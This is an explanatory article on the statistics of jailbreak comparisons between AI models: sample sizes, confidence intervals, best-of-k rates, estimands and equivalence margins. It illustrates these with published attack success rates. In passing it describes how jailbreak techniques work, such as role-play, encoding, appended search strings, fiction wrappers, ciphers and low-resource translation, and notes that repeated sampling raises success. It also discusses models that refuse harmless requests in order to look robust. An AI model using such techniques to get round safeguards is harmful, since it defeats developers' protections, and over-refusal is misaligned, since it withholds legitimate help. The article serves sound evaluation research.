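# Sample sizes and margins for claiming that one AI model is less jailbreak-robust than another

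## How jailbreak comparisons are made, and the statistics they need

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse requests for help with things like malware, weapons and harassment, and many also filter what users send and what the model returns. To get around these safeguards, some jailbreaks present the harmful request as role-play, some translate or encode it, and some attach a string of characters that a search program has found to be effective. Developers, security firms and academics measure how often such attempts succeed. They use the results, usually a pair of percentages, to argue that a new version of a model is safer than the last, or that one company's model is easier to jailbreak than another's.

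### From a request to an attack success rate

Each percentage comes from a test that starts with a request, which is a plainly stated harmful task that the model is supposed to refuse. Shared collections of requests let different teams test on the same material. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) published one of the best known, *HarmBench*. They wrote its 510 requests, 400 of which are text-only, after summarising the usage policies of four AI companies.

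Testers then apply a technique, which is a family of jailbreaks that work the same way and fit many requests. An attack is one technique applied to one request and sent to one model. A judge, often another program but sometimes a person, decides whether the response is a break, meaning that the model actually did what the request asked. The attack success rate is the number of breaks divided by the number of attempts. In the notation of Mazeika and colleagues, the judge scores each response 1 for a break and 0 otherwise, and the rate is the average score.

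The same model can get very different jailbreak rates depending on how it is tested. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the length at which testers cut off the model's response could change the rate by up to 30%. They considered comparisons across earlier papers effectively meaningless because those papers had not standardised this length. They also found that many existing judges misclassified awkward cases, such as a response that opens with a refusal and then complies. A fair comparison therefore needs at least the same requests, settings and judge for both models.

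An attack success rate describes only the attacks that the testers ran. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) draws a parallel with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the usual one. A doctor who calls the new treatment better is talking about patients outside the trial. Likewise, someone who calls one model less robust than another is talking about attacks that nobody has run yet. The quantity that testers want to know about that wider population of attacks is the estimand, and the attack success rate is only an estimate of it.

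### One hundred breaks against 140

Suppose a company is thinking of replacing its current model (the reference model) with another (the candidate model). Its testers apply 20 techniques to each of 100 requests and send the resulting 2,000 attacks once to each model. Of these, 100 break the reference model (5%) and 140 break the candidate (7%). The difference, the candidate's rate minus the reference's, is 2 percentage points. A positive difference means the candidate did worse.

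If the testers had picked another 2,000 attacks of the same kind, both counts would have been slightly different. The standard error is roughly the typical distance between the rate in a sample and the rate in the population it was drawn from. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n) for a yes-or-no outcome, where p is the observed rate and n is the number of attacks. For the reference model that is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000), or 0.49 percentage points, and for the candidate it is 0.57 points. For two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, which here is √(0.49² + 0.57²), or about 0.75 points.

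A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from about 0.5 to 3.5 points. The 95% is the share of such intervals that would contain the true difference if testers repeated the whole exercise many times and the formula's assumptions held.

The interval for the difference needs its own calculation. Here it excludes zero, even though the reference model's own interval (4.0% to 6.0%) slightly overlaps the candidate's (5.9% to 8.1%). A reader who saw only the overlap might wrongly conclude that chance could easily explain the gap. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistical results, and it lists misreadings of overlapping intervals among the errors.

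The same numbers can be used for a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is usually that there is no difference, which here means that the two models are equally easy to break. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption in the calculation, were true. A difference of 2 points lies 2.67 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.008. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 0.05. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains that testing at the 0.05 threshold amounts to checking whether the 95% interval excludes zero.

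The p-value of 0.008 is calculated by assuming that the two models are equally robust, so it can't mean that there is a 0.8% chance that they are. Lytsy and colleagues found misunderstandings of this sort in every group that the studies covered, including people who teach statistical methods. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) adds that a small p-value shows that the data fit badly with the whole set of assumptions, but not which assumption is wrong. This matters a good deal for jailbreak tests, where the fault may lie in the null hypothesis or in a background assumption that nobody thought to question.

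The standard error of 0.75 points is naive because it rests on two questionable assumptions. The first is that the two models' results are independent, although both models faced the same attacks. This assumption usually makes the interval too wide because, as Miller shows, part of the error cancels when the same items are hard for both models. The second is that the 2,000 attacks are independent of each other, although they share 20 techniques. This assumption usually makes the interval too narrow.

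A Type I error is declaring a difference between models that are equally robust. A significance threshold of 0.05 limits this to about 5% of comparisons between such models. A Type II error is missing a difference that exists, and power is the chance of detecting a true difference of a stated size. If the true attack success rates were 5% and 7%, a test with 2,000 independent attacks per model would reach significance about 76% of the time. With 500 attacks per model, the power falls to about 27%.

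Differences are even harder to detect in models that rarely break. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that a test with HarmBench's 400 text requests would have an 18.7% chance of detecting a drop in the rate from 1% to 0.5%. A tester who found no significant change would therefore learn very little. Greenland and colleagues stress that a large p-value often means only that the data cannot discriminate among many competing hypotheses, including "no difference".

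### Cisco's fifty requests

In late January 2025, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was in the news, Cisco published a security test that its researchers had run with colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. Although the models are now old, the test is still a good exercise because the same sample supports one ranking but not another.

The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench and ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on them. They set the models' temperature, which controls how random the responses are, to zero. This makes a rerun more likely to give the same result, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from testing these 50 requests rather than others. Software detected refusals, and people helped verify the jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded on all 50 requests for R1, a success rate of 100%. The rate was 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview, which much of the coverage shortened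 to o1, and SecurityWeek reported rates between 36% and 96% for the remaining models.

Dyos (2025) wrote in the Fortune article *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* that the researchers had used 50 common jailbreak prompts, but the 50 items were requests. The algorithm searched for a jailbreak for each request, and Cisco counted the share of requests for which it found one. So 26% means that the algorithm found a jailbreak for about one request in four, not that about one attack in four got through.

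For R1's 50 breaks in 50, the usual formula gives a standard error of exactly zero, because 1 − p is zero. The interval shrinks to a point, wrongly implying that no request could ever fail. Bowyer and colleagues cite this collapse as one reason to avoid the formula in small tests. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities instead. If each request breaks the model with probability p, all 50 do so with probability p⁵⁰. The lower limit is the value of p at which this would happen only 2.5% of the time, and solving p⁵⁰ = 0.025 gives 0.929. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, gives the general formula for this limit, (α/2)^(1/N) for N successes in N trials, where α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The data are compatible with any true rate from about 93% upwards, for requests like HarmBench's and for this algorithm, which is a strong result for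 a test that Cisco says cost less than $50.

Ranking R1 against other models is harder. Gizmodo gave the rate for Meta's Llama 3.1 as 96%, or 48 of 50. The algorithm failed only twice across both models, both times against Llama. If the two models were equally easy to break, two failures would fall on the same model about half the time by chance, just as two tossed coins match about half the time. Fisher's exact test, which makes this reasoning precise, gives a p-value of 0.49.

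A third pair comes from Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*, which reports 36% (18 of 50) for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The intervals below use Newcombe's hybrid score method, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues consider better than the usual formula for small samples.

| Models | Breaks out of 50 | Difference in points | 95% interval | p-value (Fisher) |
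|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, o1-preview | 50, 13 | 74 | 59 to 84 | below 0.000001 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview | 18, 13 | 10 | −8 to 27 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 | 50, 48 | 4 | −4 to 13 | 0.49 |

Chance in the choice of requests cannot plausibly explain the gap between R1 and o1-preview, but it could easily explain the other two gaps. R1 and Llama 3.1 may still differ, since the interval allows for R1 being 13 points worse, but fifty requests are too few to tell. Kaur points out that comparing two models takes more data than bounding the rate of one, and the R1 comparisons are an example.

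Cisco contrasted R1 with other leading models that showed "at least partial resistance", but one of them, Llama 3.1, resisted only two requests. The post also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised R1's safety. Llama 3.1 is a reason to doubt this, because it did about as badly and wasn't trained with those methods.

The company's later work uses far larger samples. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, put 2,006 single-message prompts to each of 15 models and reported a margin of error for every rate, at most ±2.11 points, to discourage readers from overinterpreting small gaps in rank. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 2.19% and GPT-5.4's was 2.74%. The naive interval for that difference runs from −0.4 to 1.5 points, so even forty times as many prompts as in 2025 are too few to separate the two models. DeepSeek's models have remained easy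 to break. *Security Stress Test*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in May 2026, reports success rates of 98–100% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every domain tested.

### What a significant difference leaves open

The 2-point difference in the invented comparison is significant, at least on the naive calculation, but it is unclear what quantity differs. The chance that a single try breaks a model is different from the chance that at least one of many tries does, and the choice between them can change the verdict. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were indistinguishable on single messages, but attacks that adapt over several turns had success rates of 11.16% and 24.68% against them in Conley and Chang's tests. The success rate also depends on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that asking unchanged requests several times produced a success rate of 100% when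 the check looked only for phrases of refusal, and 50% under a stricter judge. If the judge errs more often on one model than on the other, the standard error will not show it.

A statistically significant gap can still be small. With 200,000 independent attacks per model, rates of 5.0% and 5.2% would also differ significantly, but few companies would reject a model over that difference. Whether a 2-point gap is too large depends on what the extra breaks would let an attacker do and what the company gains by switching, and a p-value measures neither.

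For a claim about jailbreaks in general, the effective sample size may be closer to 20, the number of techniques, than to 2,000. If one technique accounted for nearly all of the candidate's 40 extra breaks, the testers would have found a real weakness to that technique, but they would have little reason to expect the candidate to break more often than the other model under a new one.

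## Which success rate is being compared

In the invented comparison, 5% of attacks broke the reference model and 7% broke the candidate. Suppose the reference model's 100 breaks fell on 100 different requests, each of which succeeded with exactly one of the 20 techniques. Suppose the candidate's 140 breaks all fell on the same seven requests, which succeeded with every technique. Someone who tries one random technique on one random request is more likely to succeed against the candidate. But someone who tries all 20 techniques on each request gets an answer to every request from the reference model, and to only seven in 100 from the candidate. The same 4,000 results support opposite rankings, and more data wouldn't settle which is right because each ranking uses a different success rate.

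### The parts of an estimand

Drug regulators have a similar problem when patients in a trial start taking a second medicine. The trial can estimate how patients fare on the drug plus whatever else they end up taking, or how they would have fared if no other medicine had been available. The US Food and Drug Administration's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) asks researchers to choose between such targets before the trial starts. An estimand, the guidance's term for such a target, specifies the treatments, the population of patients, the variable recorded for each patient and the summary that compares the groups. Under the guidance, researchers should settle the question first and then decide what data they need to answer it.

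A jailbreak comparison needs the same kind of specification. Here is one for the invented comparison:

| Part of the estimand | One possible choice |
|---|---|
| Requests | Harmful tasks of the kind that the 100 requests represent |
| Techniques | The 20 tested techniques, with equal weight |
| Attempts | One try for each technique on each request |
| Model settings | The developer's defaults, including temperature and reasoning mode |
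| Success criterion | The response gives real help with the request |
| System | The bare model, without separate filters |
| Summary | The candidate's rate minus the reference model's |

Each of the first two rows can refer to either a fixed list or a wider population. *New Report*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second estimate has a wider confidence interval because it accounts for the choice of questions, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population.

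The choice of attack techniques can also favour one model. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several attack programs up to 1,000 times on each of 159 HarmBench requests. A program that adds generated strings to requests eventually broke Llama-3.1-8B on all of them and GPT-4.1-mini on 75%. A program that rewrites requests broke Llama on 99% and GPT-4.1-mini on almost 100%. Only the first program makes GPT-4.1-mini look much more robust, and the developers of that program had trained it on a close relative of the Llama model. A set of techniques developed mostly against one of the two models is likely to make that model look worse.

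Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In Cisco's 2026 tests, multi-turn attacks succeeded against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 88.30% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 43.47% with it on. Results can also change between reruns, even at temperature 0. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that responses flipped between refusal and compliance on reruns at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

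Commercial products often use filters as well as the model. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attack on the whole system as successful only if it passes a filter on the input, draws a harmful response from the model and passes a filter on the output. One attack it tested succeeded 99% of the time against the bare model Mistral-7B, but OpenAI's moderation filter caught practically every instance. Another, which disguises requests as programming tasks, succeeded only 42% of the time, yet 64% of its instances passed the same filter. Filters could change comparisons between models in the same way, so a result for two bare models is weak evidence about two products with different filters.

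### Two conditions for a meaningful comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues express these choices as a probabilistic threat model. In security, a threat model describes what an attacker wants and can do. Theirs has three components, written (s, 𝒟, 𝒞):

- s is the ideal success criterion. It gives 1 to a response that really is a break and 0 to any other response.
- 𝒟 is a probability distribution over requests, which makes some requests more likely to come up than others.
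- 𝒞 is the set of conditions, such as the attacker's resources, information and access to the model, and it also covers the jailbreaking method.

A further rule, called aggregation, turns the results of individual attempts into one result per request. For a single attempt, the estimand is the probability that a request drawn from 𝒟 gets a response that counts as a break under s. With best-of-k aggregation, it is the probability that at least one of k responses to the request counts as a break.

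Their first condition for comparing two rates is conceptual coherence: the two estimands must be worth comparing. A new treatment's two-year survival rate and the old treatment's three-year rate would fail this condition. The second condition is measurement validity: each rate must accurately measure its estimand. The testers' actual requests stand in for 𝒟 and their judge stands in for s, and either can be a poor substitute. For example, the judge may make more errors on one model than on the other.

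A more basic problem is that some test requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A model that answers the harmless ones hasn't been jailbroken. Counting those answers as jailbreaks distorts the success rate, and adding more requests like them would make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

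### One try against 392

The main case study in the same paper is about two attacks on a version of Meta's Llama 2. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0.31 for a program that searches for a string of characters to add to each request, and 0.89 for their own method, which varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They concluded that their method was more effective.

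The search program got one response per request. The other method used 49 combinations of settings and drew eight responses from each, so it had 392 tries per request, and a scoring program picked the most promising response for the judge. If a request has a 1% chance of breaking the model on each independent try, the chance of at least one break in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The gap between 0.31 and 0.89 could therefore arise even if the method with the higher rate were no better on any single try. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, which would count the search program as successful if any of 392 strings it produced along the way broke the model.

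To see how much the settings contributed, they drew 49 responses per request under each combination of settings. The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, but others went from almost no chance to a small one, so many more requests succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

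To test plain repetition, they then sent the 160 unmodified requests from Chu and colleagues' study to a smaller version of Llama 2, drawing 50 responses to each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a break. In the original study, 31% of the unmodified requests had succeeded on a single try. The best of the 17 jailbreak techniques had reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others were below 60%.

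The two studies did not use identical judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Some of the 160 requests were harmless, and a stricter set might have produced a lower figure. Still, the rerun is good evidence that a best-of-50 rate should be compared with a best-of-50 baseline. Without one, testers may credit a technique with jailbreaks that asking again would have produced.

### How more tries can reverse the order

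If each try on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p varies across requests, the best-of-k rate is the average of this expression over all requests. The one-shot rate is the average of p, but the best-of-k rate also depends on how evenly p is spread across requests.

In a hypothetical comparison of two models, every request has a 2% chance of jailbreaking model A on each try. For model B, one request in ten has a 50% chance on each try, and the rest never succeed.

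| Tries per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 9.8% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 10.0% |

Model B is less robust up to five tries, and model A is less robust from the sixth. The best choice of k, the number of tries, depends on the deployment. If many people each try once, model B will give more harmful responses, and the one-shot rate is the right guide if harm grows with the number of those responses. If one determined person needs a single answer and can automate the attempts, the best-of-100 rate is more relevant. A service that suspends accounts after a few suspicious messages may keep k small.

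Real systems show the same unevenness. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives prompt injection success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Prompt injections hide instructions in material that a model processes, but the same arithmetic applies to them as to jailbreaks. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The lower observed rates suggest that some targets are much harder than others or that repeated attempts tend to fail together. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic publishes results at several numbers of attempts, whereas OpenAI publishes a single score from a different internal test. Readers can't compare the two companies' models from those figures.

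Testers also can't work out a best-of-k rate from a one-shot rate. Feng and colleagues use a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β, to model how the chance of a successful jailbreak on each try varies across requests. For large N, the share of requests that remain unbroken after N tries is then roughly proportional to N to the power −α. A small α means that many requests have chances very close to zero, so that share shrinks slowly. To estimate α, testers need repeated tries on each request, which the invented comparison doesn't have for any single technique.

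Even with 100 tries per request, plugging each request's observed rate into the formula can give a misleading estimate, because a request that never succeeded counts as impossible. Feng and colleagues found that this method missed the actual best-of-1,000 rate by 12 points on average, against 1.7 points for the method based on the beta distribution. They also found that the ranking of two attacks against GPT-4.1-mini reversed as the number of tries grew. Randomly altering the letters of a request did worse on one try than the program that adds generated strings, but it was ahead by 15 tries and led by 93% to 75% after 1,000.

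*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the October 2026 study, found a larger reversal between two techniques tested on 50 requests against the open model Vicuna-7B. In the original set-up, a technique that wraps requests in fiction got one response per request and succeeded on 32%. A technique that repeatedly rewrites requests ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. When the researchers allowed the fiction technique five responses and cut the rewriting technique to one search of up to five rounds, the fiction technique succeeded on 66% and the rewriting technique on 16%.

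Both gaps are more than three naive standard errors wide, so the choice of 50 requests probably doesn't explain them. But the researchers did not repeat the complete experiment or claim statistical significance. The change also removed four of the rewriting technique's five starting points, so the number of responses may not be the only cause. The change reversed a ranking of attacks, but the overall order of the three models in the study stayed the same.

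In Cisco's figures, single-message attacks succeeded much more often on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite than on GPT-5.4 (34.05% against 2.74%), but attacks over several turns succeeded less often (7.89% against 24.68%). Both differences are far too large to be sampling error.

A conversation of ten messages isn't the same as ten separate tries, since the attacker can build on earlier responses. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore treats single-attempt, multi-attempt and multi-turn rates as different estimands. The survey adds that a curve of success against number of attempts depends on the attack generator and the judge as well as the model. Two curves are comparable only if testers used the same generator, judge and sampling rules for both.

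### Compliance without useful help

Suppose a small model that knows little complies with 40% of attacks, but only 1% of attacks produce an answer that would help anyone do harm. A more capable model complies with 5% of the same attacks and gives useful help in 4%. The small model is eight times easier to break if a break means failing to refuse, but four times harder if it means giving useful help.

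The choice of criterion can have an even larger effect in practice. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. The attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when any response without a listed refusal phrase counted as a break. It succeeded in only 4 cases (2.7%) under a stricter criterion, which combined ratings of how specific and convincing each answer was and gave refusals a score of zero. In 31 of 50 final responses, Vicuna had merely translated the request back into English. The researchers had not validated the stricter judge for this purpose, but a translation of the request plainly isn't a harmful answer.

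*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) likewise proposes judging a response by its accuracy and substance, not just by whether its content looks harmful. That criterion is better for claims about the help an attacker can get today, but poor for claims about safety training, because the small model scores low only because it lacks knowledge, and a more knowledgeable successor with the same training might be dangerous. Testers who care about both should report how often each model complies and how often its answers are useful.

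Partly useful responses are harder to classify as successes or failures. *MT-JailBench* (2026) describes conversations in which the model refuses the final request after supplying useful intermediate information. When three judges had to agree that a break had occurred, the measured success rates fell most for attacks that had originally relied on lenient judges. Testers therefore need to decide in advance whether partial help counts as a success.

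### Robustness through refusing everything

A model that refused every message would be robust in the narrow sense that its attack success rate would be zero, but it would give no harmless help either. Less extreme cases are harder to notice. Suppose a new version of a model cuts the attack success rate from 5% to 3% while its refusals of harmless requests rise from 2% to 30%. The new version is harder to jailbreak, but its developer may not have taught it to recognise harmful requests better, because it could simply be refusing more of everything.

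Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a treatment with better survival may not be superior once doctors consider its side effects. Unnecessary refusals are a comparable side effect, and measuring them takes a separate set of harmless requests. Xin and colleagues paired each of their 417 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, which shows whether a filter reacts to the harm or only to the topic. They tested filters, but the same design would work for models. *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) notes that recent evaluations increasingly weigh blocked attacks against blocked harmless messages.

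A robustness comparison is clearer if it uses the attack success rate as its estimand and reports the refusal rate on harmless requests separately. Combining the two rates into one score would require arbitrary weights, and a reader couldn't tell which rate had changed. To support a claim that a model is safer without refusing more harmless requests, the comparison needs the refusal rate as a second estimand, with its own test.

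### Whether any single rate can capture robustness

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, object to the usual practice of reporting one rate per attack. Most attacks have adjustable parameters, and papers tend to report the combination that works best. Maple and colleagues also ask for the average over all tested combinations and the union, meaning the share of requests on which at least one combination succeeded. Their tests used 100 HarmBench requests. They ran a rewriting attack on two small open models, using three templates with one to three rounds each. They also ran 36 versions of a cipher attack on those two models and a third.

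| Attack | Model | Best version | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Rewriting | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Cipher | Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Cipher | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Cipher | Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

The best version of the cipher attack on Mistral-7B succeeded five times as often as the average version, but it failed on 19 requests where other versions succeeded. Still, the order of the models here is the same whether we compare best, average or union rates. Under the rewriting attack, Qwen3-0.6B has a higher rate than Mistral-7B on all three. Under the cipher attack, Mistral-7B has the highest rate on all three and Llama-3.1-8B the lowest. With only 100 requests, the six-point gap between the best rewriting results could be due to chance, but the 29-point gap between the best cipher results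 for Mistral-7B and Qwen3-0.6B almost certainly isn't.

So the objection defeats the claim that either Mistral-7B or Qwen3-0.6B is simply less robust than the other. The data still support a narrower claim about a specific success rate, such as that the best of these 36 cipher attacks breaks Mistral-7B on more HarmBench requests than Qwen3-0.6B. Someone who wants to make a broader claim can choose several rates in advance and require the models to rank in the same order on all of them, though this is a harder standard to meet.

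Testers who name a rate could still have computed ten and picked the one that favours their model. Fixing the estimand before the test, as the FDA guidance requires, prevents this but doesn't ensure that the rate is relevant. For example, a company whose users can retry without limit learns little from a one-shot comparison.

The guidance also warns researchers who use old results to plan the size of a new trial that the earlier studies may have had a different estimand. The same caution applies to a tester who takes a 5% success rate from a published best-of-ten test as the expected rate for a one-shot test. The true one-shot rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, depending on how the breaks are spread over requests, so the test might be far too small.

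## Less robust, no less robust, equivalent, or undecided

After choosing a success rate, the testers in the invented comparison still have to say what they are claiming about the 2-point difference. A critic might claim that the candidate is less robust. The company's managers probably care more about whether it is so much less robust that they shouldn't switch. Its developers might call it "no less robust", which could mean that it is not much worse or that the two models are practically the same. These claims need different tests, and the same data can support one without settling another.

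### Five claims and their null hypotheses

Testers support a claim by rejecting a null hypothesis that contradicts it. In the table, d is the candidate's true rate minus the reference model's, and M is the margin, the largest loss of robustness the testers will accept.

| Claim | Null hypothesis to reject |
|---|---|
| The candidate is less robust | d ≤ 0 |
| The candidate is less robust by more than the margin | d ≤ M |
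| The candidate is non-inferior | d ≥ M |
| The models are equivalent | d ≤ −M or d ≥ M |
| The data do not decide | None |

The last claim, "undecided", has no null hypothesis because it describes the data rather than the models. It applies when the testers cannot reject the null hypotheses that matter to them.

Non-inferiority allows the candidate model to be less robust, provided the difference is smaller than the margin. Equivalence also requires any gain in robustness to be smaller than the margin. A company deciding whether to switch models usually needs only non-inferiority, since it wouldn't reject a model for being harder to jailbreak. Equivalence suits a claim that a change, such as compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware, makes no practical difference in either direction.

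### Reading one interval against zero and the margin

Testers can check each claim by seeing where a single 95% confidence interval for d lies relative to zero, M and −M. This works because the interval contains the values of d that the data do not reject at the 5% level. The candidate is less robust if the whole interval lies above zero, and non-inferior if the whole interval lies below M.

Here are five possible results with an illustrative margin of 3 points. The intervals use the naive formula, which treats all attacks as independent.

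| Breaks (reference, candidate) | Attacks per model | 95% interval for d | Less robust | Worse by more than 3 points | Non-inferior | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 220 | 2,000 | 4.3 to 7.7 | shown | shown | ruled out | ruled out |
| 25, 35 | 500 | −0.9 to 4.9 | open | open | open | open |
| 100, 140 | 2,000 | 0.5 to 3.5 | shown | open | open | open |
| 400, 560 | 8,000 | 1.3 to 2.7 | shown | ruled out | shown | shown |
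| 25, 18 | 500 | −3.9 to 1.1 | open | ruled out | shown | open |

Three of these results have the same attack success rates, 5% and 7%, and differ only in the number of attacks. With 500 attacks per model, the testers can't establish any of the claims. With 2,000, they can say that the candidate is less robust but not whether the loss exceeds the margin. With 8,000, they can say that the candidate is less robust and that the models are equivalent. Both claims can be true because equivalence only means that the difference is smaller than the margin.

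In the last result, the candidate was jailbroken less often than the reference model. That is enough to show non-inferiority even with 500 attacks, but the candidate could be almost 4 points more robust, so equivalence is undecided.

A report that non-inferiority "was not shown" could describe either the result with 220 breaks, where the data contradict non-inferiority, or the one with 140, where the data are too imprecise to tell. Publishing the interval lets readers see which it is.

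### The two one-sided tests procedure

The null hypothesis for equivalence has two halves, and the standard procedure tests each half separately. Researchers call it two one-sided tests, or TOST. They usually cite Donald Schuirmann's 1987 paper on whether two formulations of a drug deliver the same amount to the body, or Daniël Lakens's 2017 primer in a psychology journal. For the result with 8,000 attacks per model, the steps are:

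1. Fix the margin and the significance level before testing, here 3 points and 5%.
2. Test the null hypothesis that d is 3 points or more. The observed difference is 2 points and its standard error is 0.375, so it lies 2.67 standard errors below 3. The one-sided p-value is 0.004.
3. Test the null hypothesis that d is −3 points or less. The observed difference lies more than 13 standard errors above −3, so this p-value is practically zero.
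4. Declare equivalence only if both p-values are below 5%. The larger one, 0.004, serves as the p-value for equivalence.

To claim non-inferiority, the testers need to pass only the test against +3 points. With 2,000 attacks per model, the observed difference is 1.33 standard errors below 3. The p-value is 0.09, so the testers can claim neither non-inferiority nor equivalence.

Running two tests doesn't increase the risk of a false positive here, although it usually does. The true difference can't be both at least 3 and at most −3, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true. The testers wrongly declare equivalence only if they reject a true null hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time.

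A 5% equivalence test corresponds to a 90% confidence interval instead of a 95% one because it combines two one-sided tests, each at 5%. One test rejects "d is 3 or more" when the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors is below 3. The other rejects "d is −3 or less" when the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors is above −3. Both tests reject exactly when the interval from 1.645 standard errors below the estimate to 1.645 above it fits between −3 and 3. That interval leaves 5% in each tail, so it is a 90% interval.

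Some guides recommend a stricter rule. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, tells engineers to check whether the 95% interval fits inside the margin, which is equivalent to running each one-sided test at 2.5%. The five results above are the same under either rule, but others aren't. With 3,500 attacks per model and rates of 5% and 7%, the 90% interval runs from 1.1 to 2.9 points and the 95% interval from 0.9 to 3.1, so the models are equivalent by the 90% interval but not by the 95% interval. Testers should therefore choose the confidence level in advance, along with the margin.

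### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

Failing to find a significant difference does not show that two models are equally robust, though testers often report it that way. As Krishnamachari points out, a non-significant result is consistent with equivalence but also with too little data. The result with 25 and 35 breaks has a p-value of about 0.18, yet its confidence interval extends to the candidate being nearly 5 points worse.

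In Cisco's test of 50 requests, for example, the gap between DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 was not significant, and its interval includes differences of more than 3 points in either direction. With a 3-point margin, the comparison is therefore undecided.

Conley and Chang's larger test also found no clear difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 on single messages, but its naive interval is narrow enough to call the two models equivalent within 3 points. That is a weak claim because 3 points is more than the attack success rate against either model.

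Schuirmann's paper compared TOST with a more careful version of the shortcut, in which researchers accept equivalence if the difference isn't significant and the test had enough power to detect a difference that mattered. This deals with the worst cases of too little data, but collecting more data can prevent a finding of equivalence by making a small difference significant. In the test with 8,000 attacks per model, the 2-point difference is significant, so researchers couldn't claim equivalence under this rule, even though the data rule out a difference as large as 3 points.

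### Significant and still negligible

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports this combination in a study of scaffolds, which are software that wraps a model in extra steps. The ReAct scaffold lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, a multi-agent scaffold adds a second copy of the model as a critic, and a map-reduce scaffold splits a task into parts and merges the answers. Six models answered questions directly and through each scaffold. The questions tested for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and appropriate refusals. The statistical problem is the same as in comparing the jailbreak robustness of two models, although the study compared scaffolds and did not use jailbreaks.

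Gringras registered a 2-point margin before collecting the data. Across 60,112 responses, ReAct lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points. The drop was significant (p = 0.017 after correction for three comparisons), but its 90% interval was 0.3 to 1.2 points, well inside the margin. So ReAct probably does some harm, about one extra unsafe answer in 133, and the data rule out an average harm as large as 2 points.

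The finding of significance is also the more fragile of the two. If the analysis ignores that both versions got the same questions, the 95% interval widens and includes zero, but the 90% interval still fits inside the margin.

Gringras also tested each scaffold on each of the four benchmarks, and 4 of the 12 comparisons met the standard for equivalence. The other eight were not all alike. Reading their 90% intervals against the margin gives:

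- four in which the scaffold lowered safety by more than 2 points;
- two in which it raised safety by more than 2 points;
- two in which it was non-inferior, but an improvement of 2 points or more remained possible.

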